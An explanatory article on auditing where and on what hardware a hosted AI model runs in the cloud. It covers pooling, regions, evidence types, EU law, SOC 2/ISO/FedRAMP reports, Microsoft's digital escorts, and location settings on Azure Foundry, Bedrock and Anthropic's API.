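# Auditing where and how a hosted AI model runs when the cloud hides its machines

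## What cloud customers are not told about their machines

Cloud computing means renting computing power over a network from a company that runs the data centres and maintains the machines. Many organisations that hold the rights to an AI model and are responsible for its behaviour (the model's owners) have no data centre, so they run the model through a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud, whose machines also serve many other customers, called tenants. Auditing such a deployment means establishing from outside which machines run the model, where they are and who controls them.

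Suppose a company has trained a model that summarises patients' records and hosts it on a cloud platform. A hospital wants to buy the service, and its data-protection officer asks which country the model runs in, which chips it runs on, and which other customers use the same machines. The company's account with the cloud provider shows the name of a region, some settings and a bill. The company can tell the country from the region, if it trusts the provider. It can identify the chips only if it bought certain kinds of hosting. It has no information about the other customers.

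### Why providers pool their machines

Under the standard definition of cloud computing, customers generally neither choose nor know exactly where their machines are, though they may be able to pick a country, a state or a data centre. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes this location independence under resource pooling, one of five essential characteristics of a cloud. Resource pooling means that the provider serves many customers from a common stock, with "different physical and virtual resources dynamically assigned and reassigned according to consumer demand". Another characteristic, measured service, requires metering that both the provider and the customer can see, so customers can expect to know exactly how much they used even if they know only roughly where.

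Providers pool machines mainly because dedicated ones stand idle. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 779 models on Alibaba Cloud's model marketplace. The least popular 94.1% received 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of some 30,000 graphics processors (GPUs). *C2CServe* (2026) found that in a separate three-week Alibaba trace of 89 models, the median active model was idle for 96% of the hours observed.

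Letting models take turns on a GPU, one whole request at a time, recovers only part of this, because a language model takes many seconds to answer. If $M$ models each receive random requests at a rate $\lambda$, and an answer takes $T$ seconds on average, then the expected number of busy models at any moment is $M(1 - e^{-\lambda T})$. For 100 models, each with a request every 27 seconds and answers of about 17 seconds, roughly 46 are busy at once, so each GPU can serve only about two of the 100 models. Xiang and colleagues built a system that can switch models partway through an answer, between tokens (words or fragments of words). It fits up to seven models on a GPU, and in a trial deployment it cut the GPUs needed for a few dozen models from 1,192 to 213.

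*ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gentler arrangement at the Chinese company Ant Group. When a model has had no requests for a while, the platform moves its weights (the numbers that make up the model) to the server's ordinary memory and lends the GPUs to other work. When the next request arrives, a large model is back in about four seconds, compared with more than four minutes for a start from scratch. After replaying a week of traffic on 1,100 GPUs, Shi and colleagues estimate that a platform could lend out 38% of the GPU time, an upper bound that assumes borrowers always have work waiting. The customer pays only while its model is using a GPU. How often the GPUs change hands matters more to an auditor. If the platform lent them out after one idle minute, it would return each GPU to its model about 99 times a day, so a true answer to the hospital's question about other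 customers could be out of date before the officer read it.

Repair and maintenance are another reason, because both are easier when no customer's work is tied to a particular server. AWS offers automatic recovery when a hardware fault impairs a virtual machine, and Google Cloud carries out maintenance around the clock.

AWS also keeps the locations of its data centres strictly confidential for physical security. It refuses customers' requests for tours on the ground that a visit would expose the many customers hosted at each site to an outsider. This secrecy is a policy that pooling does not require. Google Cloud's *Geography and regions* refers readers to the company's ISO/IEC 27001 security certificate for the full list of its data centres, but such a list does not show which one held a given model at a given time.

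### From the country down to the software

A region is a provider's named group of data centres in one area, and it is usually the most specific location a customer can choose for a model that the platform runs. AWS splits each region into at least three availability zones and gives each zone's location only as a country or, in the United States, a state. Zones in the same region can be in different states. The us-east-1 region has six zones in Virginia, and AWS has announced one in Maryland for 2026. In its oldest regions, AWS assigned the letters in zone names separately for each account opened before November 2025, so "us-east-1a" can be one place for a model's owner and another for the auditor. The zone's ID, such as use1-az1, means the same place in every account, so it is the one to record.

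Google Cloud describes its regions and zones as "logical abstractions of underlying physical resources", so a zone is not the same as a building. Its regions normally have three or more zones in at least three data centres, but in Stockholm, Mexico, Osaka and Montreal, three zones share one or two data centres. Google also leases some of its data centres, and the landlord may have access to those sites.

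AWS runs customers' virtual machines on shared hardware by default, according to its *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances* (EC2 is its service for renting virtual machines). A customer who pays for a Dedicated Instance gets a server that no other account uses, but cannot see which server it is, and the instance may move to a different one after it is stopped and restarted. A Dedicated Host requires more planning, but it shows the customer the number of processor sockets and cores and an identifier for the host, and it lets the customer return to the same physical machine. Neither product isolates everything. For example, any AWS network disks that a Dedicated Instance uses are still on shared hardware.

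A hosted model may run on several kinds of accelerator, the chips in the server that are built for AI calculations. Anthropic runs its Claude models on AWS's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all three, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The postmortem also shows why an audit should cover the software that runs on the chip. On TPUs, Anthropic's code calculated the probabilities of the next token in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into chip instructions, moved some of the steps to 32 bits. The two sets of steps could then produce different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped entirely, even though the weights and the chip were the right ones.

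### Three hosting arrangements

How far down these layers an owner can see depends on what it has bought.

With a **rented machine**, the owner runs its own code on a virtual or physical server. Mell and Grance call this infrastructure as a service. The customer controls the operating system, storage and applications, but nothing beneath them. The platform supplies some facts about the machine, which AWS's *Instance identity documents for Amazon EC2 instances* lists. They include the account, region, availability zone, instance type, launch time and private network address, but not the building, the physical server or the co-tenants (other customers on the same machine). The owner can learn more by having its own programs query the chip, time their calculations and measure network delays.

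With a **managed endpoint**, the owner hands over the model's weights and gets back a network address that answers requests, while the platform picks and runs the machines. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's managed endpoint service, accepts customers' own models. It shows owners the hardware as a number of "custom model units", which AWS's *CustomModelUnits* defines as "an abstract view of the hardware utilization" that one copy of the model needs. The unit's version number determines the price. An owner who looks up a model with AWS's *GetImportedModel* gets its name, architecture, creation time, encryption key and custom model units, but no field that identifies a chip, server or data centre.

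A model's owner sees least when **another company's platform sells the model**. Bedrock also offers models from outside developers, and for each developer AWS keeps a deployment account in every region where Bedrock operates. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies the developer's software into that account and runs it there, and the developer has no access to the account, Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts. However, customers can use certain models only in a mode that, according to AWS's *Data retention*, lets Bedrock share their prompts and outputs with the developer, though the machines remain just as hidden.

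The table sets out what the owner can inspect in each case, with AWS's services as the model.

| | Rented machine | Managed endpoint bought by the owner | Model sold by another company's platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Region and zone, as the platform reports them | Region, as part of the model's identifier | Regions where the platform offers the model, but no log of where a request ran |
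| Building | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Server | Host identifier on a Dedicated Host, otherwise nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Accelerator | Instance type, plus what the owner's code reads from the chip | Number and version of billing units | Nothing |
| Co-tenants | Nothing on shared hardware; a promise of none on dedicated hardware | Nothing | Nothing |
| Software | All that the owner installs, nothing beneath it | The model's architecture, not the program that serves it | What the owner delivered, not what runs now |
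| Tests open to the owner | Own programs on the machine | Prompts, outputs and response times | The same, if the owner buys access like any other customer |

The company that bills a customer for a model may not be the one that runs it. A customer can buy Claude through an AWS account in two ways. On Bedrock, AWS runs the model. On the other service, which Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes, Anthropic runs the model and AWS handles sign-in and billing. For workspaces created before 18 September 2026, Anthropic may run the model outside AWS. AWS warns that its standard certifications and audit reports do not cover the Anthropic-run service, so a buyer cannot use them as evidence of how Anthropic runs it.

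### What an auditor asks, and what counts as an answer

The auditor's list consists of the hospital's questions and the one that the two Claude services raise. *Where* does the model run, and down to which layer can anyone show it? *On what* accelerator and software does it run? *With whom* does it share the machine, at one moment and over a day? *Who operates* it, meaning which company controls the software and which controls the building? An answer to one question seldom settles another. For example, a Dedicated Instance keeps other accounts off the server but doesn't reveal where the server is.

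The evidence comes in four kinds, which differ in whom the auditor has to trust.

A promise is a statement that someone is accountable for, such as a contract clause or a sentence in the provider's documentation. It can cover any of the questions, including ones that can't be answered by measurement, but its reliability depends on the honesty and competence of whoever made it.

The platform's own reports, such as logs and the EC2 identity document, describe a particular machine or request. AWS signs the identity document, and renters can check the signature against AWS's published certificate for the region by following *Verify the instance identity document for an Amazon EC2 instance*. A valid signature shows that AWS issued the document and that nobody has altered it since. It isn't independent evidence that the contents are true, because AWS supplies both the contents and the signature.

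A measurement is something the auditor collects, such as the delay of a network signal, the speed of a calculation or the wording of an answer. It requires much less trust in the provider, but it relies on assumptions about how signals, chips and models behave, and the result is usually a probability.

An attestation is a hardware report, signed with a key inside the chip, that identifies the chip and the software it is running. It moves much of the auditor's trust from the cloud provider to the chip's manufacturer.

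### Mistakes, substitution and deception

How much evidence is enough depends on what the auditor suspects.

The mildest suspicion is that an honest provider has made a mistake without noticing, so what it reports about its own machines is wrong. Anthropic's postmortem documents such a mistake. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs, where the answers were worse. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September, a month after the error began. It had the logs, the machines and good reason to look, but its quality tests missed the fault, its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and two other bugs with different symptoms made users' reports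 confusing.

The case also suggests how much testing an outsider would need. If each test request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, an auditor would have to send about 370 to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. On Bedrock, where the same error peaked at 0.18% of requests, the auditor would have to send about 1,660. But the requests were not independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". A user who had reached a wrong server tended to return to it, and one who had reached a right server could presumably test for a long time without seeing the fault. An auditor would therefore do better to spread the requests over many accounts and sessions than to send more of them from one.

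A reseller that makes substitutions to save money is a harder case. It sells access to a certain model on certain chips, then delivers a compressed copy or uses cheaper hardware. Cheating is pointless if it costs more than it saves, so an auditor only has to make cheating and still passing the test more expensive than honest service. But the reseller also has a motive to recognise tests. Those 370 requests, sent as one conspicuous batch of standard questions, would probably expose a routing error. A reseller could forward the batch to the genuine model and keep serving its customers from the cheaper one.

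The hardest operator to audit is one that physically controls the machines and sets out to deceive. It may not be trying to save money, so making cheating more expensive may not deter it. It can write false logs, change what software reads from a chip, open the server, or relay a test, which means passing it to another machine and returning that machine's answer. Disguising the test requests and spreading them out would defeat a reseller looking for obvious batches, but it doesn't help if every request goes to a genuine copy of the model in the wrong country. Even a valid hardware signature can come from a chip in another building.

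## What laws, contracts and audit reports establish

Documents are the easiest evidence to get about a hosted model, and sometimes the only evidence. For example, no measurement can show which country's courts can order a cloud provider to hand over data. But most of these documents contain promises, and an auditor can test a promise only after working out what would break it.

If the hospital's contract for the record-summarising service commits the seller only to take appropriate care over where it handles data, no observation could contradict that commitment. If the contract instead names Germany and Ireland as the only processing countries and requires notice of any change, the auditor can check the claim that, from January to June, every machine that processed the hospital's requests was in one of those countries unless the seller gave notice. A log entry showing a request processed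 in Virginia in March would disprove the claim if the seller had given no notice. The claim is testable because it specifies a service, an activity, a set of places and a period, and because some record would look different if it were false. If nobody keeps that record or will show it to the auditor, the seller is still liable under the clause for a breach that comes to light, but the clause is weak evidence of where the model ran.

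### What four EU texts require

The most detailed duties apply to banks, insurers and other financial firms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to them since 17 January 2025, according to Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF (2025). Under Article 30 (EUR-Lex), a firm's contracts for computing services must name the "regions or countries" where the provider supplies the service and where it processes and stores data, and must require the provider to give notice before changing them. The contracts must also state whether the provider may subcontract services that support a critical or important function, which roughly means one whose failure would seriously harm the firm. For those functions, the firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator have "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", and may copy relevant documents on site. If an inspection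 would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on other forms of assurance, an exception that is especially important for shared machines.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025), a subcontractor that supports a critical function must grant the same inspection rights as the provider. The contract must state where the subcontractor processes or stores data, if that is relevant. The provider must announce material changes to its subcontracting early enough for the firm to assess them, and may make them only if the firm approves or does not object within the notice period. If the provider ignores an objection, the firm can end the contract.

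DORA also requires each firm to keep a register of its computing contracts, which its regulator can demand to see. The register's templates, also on EUR-Lex, come close to a list of testable claims. They have separate fields for the countries where the provider supplies the service from, where data is stored, where it is processed and whose law governs the contract. Firms also list subcontractors and each provider's ultimate parent company. But these fields record no location more precise than a two-letter country code, which is vaguer than the region name a customer sees in its cloud account. Nothing in the templates identifies a building, a chip or a co-tenant.

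A model's owner that sells to a bank will find these duties in the bank's contract, even if the owner isn't a financial firm. Some providers publish guides to their own terms. For example, Cloudflare's *EU- Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* lists the paragraphs of Article 30 beside the company's contract terms, so a customer can find the clause that is supposed to meet each duty.

The hospital's rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because patients' records are personal data. Under Article 28, the hospital is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the seller is a processor, which handles it on the hospital's behalf. The seller must give the hospital all the information needed to show that it complies with the article. It must also allow and contribute to audits, including inspections, by the hospital or an auditor the hospital appoints.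 The seller needs the hospital's written authorisation to bring in another processor, such as a cloud provider, and must bind that company to the same data-protection obligations.

Article 28 of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the EU to those the hospital has instructed in writing, unless EU or national law requires them. It doesn't require the contract to list data centres or countries, so a hospital that wants named places has to negotiate for them. The audit right covers only the handling of personal data, so a model owner that wants to know what a platform did with its weights has to rely on its contract.

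The EU Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025, according to the European Commission's *Data Act explained*. Article 28, in the text on EUR-Lex, requires cloud providers to publish the jurisdiction that governs the infrastructure behind each of their services. They must also describe in general terms how they prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data in conflict with EU or national law. Contracts must list the web pages that carry this information. An auditor can read those pages without the provider's cooperation, but the article creates no right of inspection and no duty to name subcontractors. The Act also exempts services offered for a limited time for testing and evaluation, which could include a preview of a new model service.

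Auditors should check which version of the Data Act is in force, because the European Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) shows them marked against the original text.

None of these laws requires anyone to record where a model's weights are, but the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI does for a small number of models. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

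Signatories to the security appendix of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commit to keeping a secure internal registry of every device and location where they store unreleased weights, limiting physical access to data centres to the staff who need it, and inspecting those sites regularly for unauthorised people and devices. They also commit to regular outside security reviews if their own expertise is inadequate. These duties apply only to the most advanced models, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. According to the text reproduced by Zacherl (2025) in *Code of Practice*, a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, and the duties end once the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights. The duties would almost certainly not cover the hospital's summariser.

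For the models it covers, the registry would locate the weights down to the device, far more precisely than a DORA contract does. But it is internal, and the code gives customers no right to see it. It covers stored copies, so it needn't show which servers loaded the weights to answer a particular request. A developer that hosts its model on a managed endpoint couldn't compile the registry from what the platform displays. The cloud provider would have to keep a list of the devices, and the developer would need a contract that lets it obtain that list.

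### How to read an outside audit

Most customers never inspect a cloud provider themselves, but instead read a report or certificate from an auditor the provider hired. The auditor examines controls, which are the procedures and settings meant to keep the service as the provider describes it. For example, the auditor may check that only approved staff can enter a data centre, or that two engineers must approve any change to how requests are routed. The auditor doesn't follow one customer's model from server to server, so that model could have run in the wrong country for a week even if the report has no findings.

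An EU delegated regulation of March 2024 for financial firms (on EUR-Lex) contains a good checklist for assessing certificates and provider-supplied reports. Firms may not rely solely on these documents over time. Before using them for a critical function, a firm must check that they cover the systems and key controls it has identified and are not obsolete, that the auditor is competent, and that the audit tested whether the controls worked in practice. The firm must also have a contractual right to request a different scope and to carry out its own audits. Organisations outside finance don't have to follow this checklist, but the hospital could adopt it.

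An audit report's scope statement names the services, and usually the sites, that the auditor examined. If it lists the services the provider offered in March and the AI service launched in June, the report provides no evidence about the AI service. Anthropic's sales page *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists SOC 2 Type 2 and several ISO certifications beside regional hosting on three cloud platforms, but doesn't state which sites or services each one covers. A buyer would need the scope statements to learn whether a certificate covers Anthropic's own systems, the data centres where a cloud provider runs the model, or both.

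**Sampling.** An auditor testing a control over a period usually checks a sample of the occasions when it should have worked. If the control failed independently on a share $p$ of occasions and the auditor checks $n$ of them at random, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. With 25 checks, the auditor has a 28% chance of missing a control failure that occurs 5% of the time. A 95% chance of catching it requires 59 checks. Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests, and 25 checks would miss a fault that rare 82% of the time. For an automatic control, auditors often test the configuration once and then check that nobody could have changed it without approval. This is efficient but works only if the configuration actually determines where the software puts the model.

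**Subcontractors.** A provider can leave a subcontractor's controls out of its report, which accountants call the carve-out method. The report names the function the subcontractor performs and the controls the provider expects it to have, but contains no tests of those controls. The company selling the summariser might have a clean report that carves out its cloud provider, and with it the data centres, so the hospital would need the cloud provider's report as well. If the cloud provider leases the building, its report might also carve out the landlord who controls the doors.

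**Controls left to the customer.** Audit reports also list controls that the customer has to operate for the provider's controls to be effective. These commonly include managing user accounts. On a cloud platform, the customer is also responsible for choosing the region. If the seller's engineers chose a setting that sends requests anywhere in the world, the provider did nothing wrong, and its audit report would not show the mistake. The auditor therefore has to check the seller's configuration separately.

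Audit evidence can be out of date by the time a customer reads the report. If a report covers the twelve months to 30 September and a hospital reads it the following May, there is no audit evidence for at least the last seven months. Providers often cover such a gap with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed. The auditor hasn't tested that statement, so it is a promise from management rather than audit evidence.

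### SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP

Cloud contracts most often mention three kinds of audit. SOC 2 is a reporting format from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a certificate shows that an organisation meets it. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for authorising cloud services for federal use. The table describes its established route, which is based on a catalogue of controls from NIST. In 2025 FedRAMP began a newer route, 20x, that relies more on automated checks.

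| | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sites | Access controls at the sites in the system description, unless the provider carves them out | Physical controls at the sites in scope; the auditor may visit only a sample | Physical controls inside the authorised boundary; at the high-impact level, data and processing must stay under US jurisdiction |
| Separation of tenants | Tests of whatever separation controls the provider describes | General access and network controls; a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27017, adds guidance on separating virtual machines | Mandatory controls on isolation and shared resources |
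| AI services | Only those in the system description | Only those in scope; a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers the management of AI | Only those inside the boundary |
| Time covered | A past period, often six to twelve months | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits | Yearly assessments, with continuous monitoring between them |
| What a customer can usually read | The full report, under a confidentiality agreement | The certificate and perhaps the list of controls, but not the auditor's working report | A public listing; federal agencies can see the detailed files |

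A SOC 2 Type 2 report is usually the most informative for the hospital's questions, because it describes individual tests and their results. An ISO certificate may name the sites but contains little about what the auditor found there. FedRAMP has the strictest location rules, but they concern US jurisdiction, so they don't help a European hospital that wants its data kept in the EU. None of the three identifies the chip that runs a customer's model or the other tenants on the server. A finding that tenant separation works is still valuable, because it addresses the harm the hospital fears from sharing a machine.

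### Joint audits and the case against individual visits

Customers can also jointly commission their own audit, which the March 2024 regulation explicitly allows financial firms to do. In Europe the main organiser is the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG), a not-for-profit association of regulated financial institutions, according to AWS News' *AWS successfully completes CCAG 2024 pooled audit with European financial institutions* (2025). The members agree on a scope, a method and a way to share the costs, as BrightTALK's *Pooled audits* describes, and the provider answers one set of questions instead of dozens. For the 2024 audit of AWS, the group used the Cloud Controls Matrix, a standard list of cloud security controls, and did fieldwork at two locations, in Europe and North America, according to the same AWS announcement.

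A joint audit has an advantage over the provider's own reports because the customers decide what to examine. But it has to suit all of them, so it is unlikely to cover a question about one firm's model. Two locations are also few for a provider that splits each region into at least three zones. A joint audit needn't even involve a visit. *Earning customer trust through a pandemic* (Urbas, 2021) reports that Google Cloud completed its 2020 audit with the group entirely remotely. Auditors can examine policies and logs adequately from a distance, but they get less independent evidence about what is inside a building.

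Providers have good reasons to prefer audit reports to individual inspections. AWS's security objection to tours applies to any shared site, and a large cloud provider has too many customers to escort through its buildings. Customers would also learn very little from a visit, because they would see racks of servers but could not tell which ones held the model without the provider's assignment records.

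I find no equally good reason in this for withholding the records themselves.

A provider could show a customer where its own model ran last month without admitting anyone to its data centres or revealing anything about other tenants. For a bank's critical functions, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) doesn't let a provider's own policies impede inspection, and the bank and provider must agree on any alternative form of assurance. European supervisors can examine the providers they designate as critical, including the security of their data centres, but these examinations cover how a provider manages risk across its services and seldom establish where one customer's model ran.

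### Who operates the cloud: Microsoft's "digital escorts"

Even customers with strict rules, detailed files and a paid assessor can fail to learn who operates their machines. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. To address this requirement, Microsoft used "digital escorts", workers in the United States with security clearances. Engineers abroad sent commands to the escorts, who entered them into the government's cloud.

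Many escorts could not judge what they were entering. One contractor advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour, with a clearance as the main requirement. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's China-based staff. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that an escort would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. However, he thought such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems. ProPublica did not establish that anyone had used the arrangement for an attack.

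Microsoft replied that its global staff had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems", that escorts received specific training and that an internal review process checked requests. It also said it had disclosed the escorts to the government. In a follow-up, ProPublica examined the 125-page security plan that Microsoft had submitted in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, the plan described escorted access for "non-screened personnel", but it never mentioned China or foreign engineers. Microsoft had demonstrated the process to Kratos, the assessor it hired and paid, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos denied that payment influenced its findings and cited its accreditation for impartiality. The Defense Department's IT agency had reviewed and accepted the plan.

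After the first report, Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the department's cloud systems. The Pentagon sent the company a "letter of concern" and opened an investigation, ProPublica later reported.

The plan's wording was accurate but incomplete, so an auditor should be wary of categories such as "non-screened personnel" or "authorised staff". John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, blamed a failure to ask the vendor "the perfect question". The hospital would do better to ask its seller for a list of the countries from which anyone, whether an employee or a contractor, can send commands to these machines, including through a supervisor. The auditor can then compare that list with access logs.

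### Testing the claim that "the model runs only in the EU"

The claim "The model runs only in the EU" appears in many sales documents. It could refer to where the provider stores data, where it processes requests, where its support staff work or whose law it has to obey. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false.

| Part of the claim | What would have to be true | Documents that could support it | What could still make it false |
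|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Weights, prompts, outputs, logs and backups stay on disks in the EU | The contract's location clause; a bank's DORA register | Copies for backup or abuse monitoring that the clause doesn't cover |
| Processing | Every machine that answers requests is in the EU | A contract term on processing, with the matching region setting; the list of subcontractors | A setting that allows requests to go elsewhere when capacity is short |
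| Support staff | Nobody outside the EU can reach the machines or the data | A list of support companies and countries; an audit report that tests remote access | Contractors, emergency access or supervised sessions that the list omits |
| Legal control | No country outside the EU can compel the provider to hand over data | The provider's Data Act web page; company records showing its ultimate parent | A parent company or subcontractor subject to foreign orders |

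Suppose the seller hosts the summariser in Frankfurt with a US-owned cloud provider, whose engineers in India cover the night shift. If the contract restricts both storage and processing to Germany, the first two parts have reasonable support. Anthropic's page on regional hosting distinguishes "data residency", where prompts and outputs are stored, from "inference residency", where Claude processes requests. A clause that covers only data residency would allow a machine in another country to process a patient's record and send back the summary.

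The claim about staff fails if the engineers in India can reach the hospital's data. European data-protection authorities treat remote access by a company outside the EU as a data transfer, even if the data stays on disks in Frankfurt. The seller would then need the hospital's instructions and a legal basis for the transfer, and the hospital could ask to see both.

The claim about legal control is the hardest to support. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid order can require a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data it controls, wherever the data is stored. Article 32 of the EU Data Act, however, requires providers to take measures against foreign government access to non-personal data that would conflict with EU law. They must also tell the customer about a request before complying, except where secrecy is necessary for law enforcement. These rules may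 protect the model's weights, but patients' records are personal data, so the GDPR's restrictions on foreign orders apply to them. A provider facing conflicting US and EU requirements has to break one law or persuade a court to narrow the order. A contract clause specifying where data is stored can't remove that conflict.

On these facts, the seller could state in the contract, at most, that it stores and processes the hospital's data in Frankfurt, that named companies in India have specified remote access, and that the cloud provider has a US parent company. The hospital might accept those terms or look for another supplier. Its auditor could now check the Frankfurt claim against the platform's settings and logs.

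## What location settings and usage logs say

The seller of the record-summarising service has promised to store and process the hospital's data in Frankfurt. Whether the platform does so depends mostly on a setting that one of the seller's engineers chose when deploying the model. The options usually range from one region to the whole world. On several platforms the widest option is the default, because it lets the provider send each request to any data centre with free machines.

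An auditor can read any platform's location promise in four steps:

1. Separate storage from processing, which for a model means running it (also called inference).
2. Find the widest area in which the setting allows processing. A label such as "EU" isn't enough, so get the list of countries or regions.
3. Find out who can change that area. The provider may be able to add places to the list, and the customer's own staff may be able to pick a different setting.
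4. Find the record that each request leaves, and check whether it shows where the model ran or only what the customer asked for.

### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft Foundry, the managed endpoint service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, runs models from a catalogue and customers' fine-tuned versions of them. Stored data stays in the Azure "geography" the customer chose, a unit larger than a region, but where requests are processed depends on the deployment type. According to Microsoft's guide to these types, a global deployment may process requests in any Azure region. A data zone deployment processes them only within the United States or the EU zone, and a regional deployment only in its own region.

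In May 2026, the EU zone covered regions in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, and Microsoft may add others without notice. Norway and Switzerland aren't in the EU. Microsoft's data-privacy guide and its list of available models both describe the zone as EU member nations only, although the model list also offers GPT-5.5 in the zone from a Norwegian and a Swiss region. The auditor should use the nine-country list because it is the most specific of the three descriptions. European law permits data transfers to Norway and Switzerland, but a seller using this zone could not truthfully promise that processing happens only in the EU.

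Microsoft is also inconsistent about the regional type. The deployment guide first gives the processing location as the deployment region, but later gives it as "Azure geography". According to the data-privacy guide, prompts stay in the customer's geography but "may be processed between regions within the geography" to manage performance and capacity. Microsoft describes its serverless deployments in almost the same words, and it promises for Azure in general that it won't store or process customer data outside the selected geography. The cautious reading is that processing is guaranteed to stay in the geography but only usually stays in the region. Frankfurt's geography might be Germany, but the model list gives "Europe" as an example of a geography. A seller that has promised processing in Frankfurt needs Microsoft to confirm in writing where it can take place.

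The regional type may not be available. In Microsoft's list, whose newest model dates from May 2026, the only model with pay-per-token regional processing in Frankfurt turns text into numbers for search and can't write a summary. Within the EU, GPT-5.1 had the option only in Sweden, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 didn't have it anywhere in the world. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, reported that Claude models had no European zone on Foundry in July 2026, so customers could choose only global processing or the US zone. Even when Azure hosted a Claude model, automatic safeguards could send flagged content to Anthropic for review.

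The customer's own staff can widen the area by creating another deployment. Administrators can block deployment types with Azure Policy, but Microsoft's sample rule blocks only the standard global type. The seller would have to add the separate codes for the global batch, global provisioned and developer types. The developer type, which is easy to overlook, is for testing fine-tuned models. Its deployments are deleted automatically after 24 hours and have no data residency guarantee, so an engineer who used one to test a new summariser on real patients' records could break the Frankfurt promise. Foundry also has a preview feature, instant access, that runs supported models in any Azure region without a deployment. A rule that checks deployments would presumably miss it.

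### Amazon Bedrock

On Bedrock, an imported model's identifier includes its region. For many catalogue models, customers use an inference profile, a named list of regions among which Bedrock routes requests. If the seller also uses a Claude model from the catalogue to check each summary for errors, the region where its program makes the request is the source region, and any region that may process the request is a destination.

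A geographic profile has destinations in one area, such as the United States or the EU, while a global profile includes all of AWS's commercial regions and can grow as AWS adds more. According to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*, the destination list of a geographic profile "will never change". To include a new region, AWS creates a new profile, and customers move to it only by changing the identifier in their own code. An audit of a geographic profile therefore stays valid for longer than an audit of Microsoft's EU zone.

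The list of destination regions can still depend on the source region. With one older Claude model, the US profile could route a request from Ohio to three regions, but a request from Oregon to only two. The auditor therefore needs the profile's identifier and the source region. The seller can send AWS a GetInferenceProfile request from that region and save the dated response, which lists every destination.

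Some destinations may be opt-in regions, which customers normally have to enable before using them. Bedrock can route requests there even if the customer hasn't enabled them, and AWS may store prompts and outputs in those regions to detect abuse. But AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* states that data "remains stored only in the source Region". Perhaps that statement covers only ordinary storage, not abuse detection. Until AWS clarifies this, the auditor should assume that a copy of a prompt could be in any opt-in region on the list.

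A customer can't remove regions from a profile's list. If an organisation-wide policy blocks even one destination, requests through the profile can fail even though the other regions remain open, so blocking everything outside Germany would break the EU profile rather than confine it to Frankfurt. A permission rule that lets staff call only one approved profile is more useful. To keep the checking model in Frankfurt, the seller would need a model that AWS offers in a single region, which rules out some Claude models. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists US, European, Australian and global profiles for that model, but no single-region endpoint.

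### The Claude API and Mistral

Customers can also send requests straight to Anthropic through its API, the interface programs use to reach its models. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes two location settings. The `inference_geo` setting controls where the model runs, and its only values are "us" and the default, "global". The workspace geo, set for each division of a customer's account, controls where Anthropic stores data and does some other work, such as converting images and running code. Its only value is "us", and customers can't change it after they create the workspace. A seller that buys directly from Anthropic therefore can't keep either storage or inference in Europe.

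Workspaces have two location controls, a default geo and a list of allowed geos. The default applies only if a request doesn't specify a geo, so any programmer can override it. The API enforces the list by rejecting requests for any other geo. If an auditor finds the default set to "us" but "global" still on the list, US-only processing depends on the seller's programmers not requesting "global". Anthropic's enterprise apps have a single switch for US-only inference. According to Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization*, owners and staff with the right permission can change it, unless the customer's contract requires US-only inference, in which case Anthropic locks it on. The switch doesn't affect storage or connected services such as Slack.

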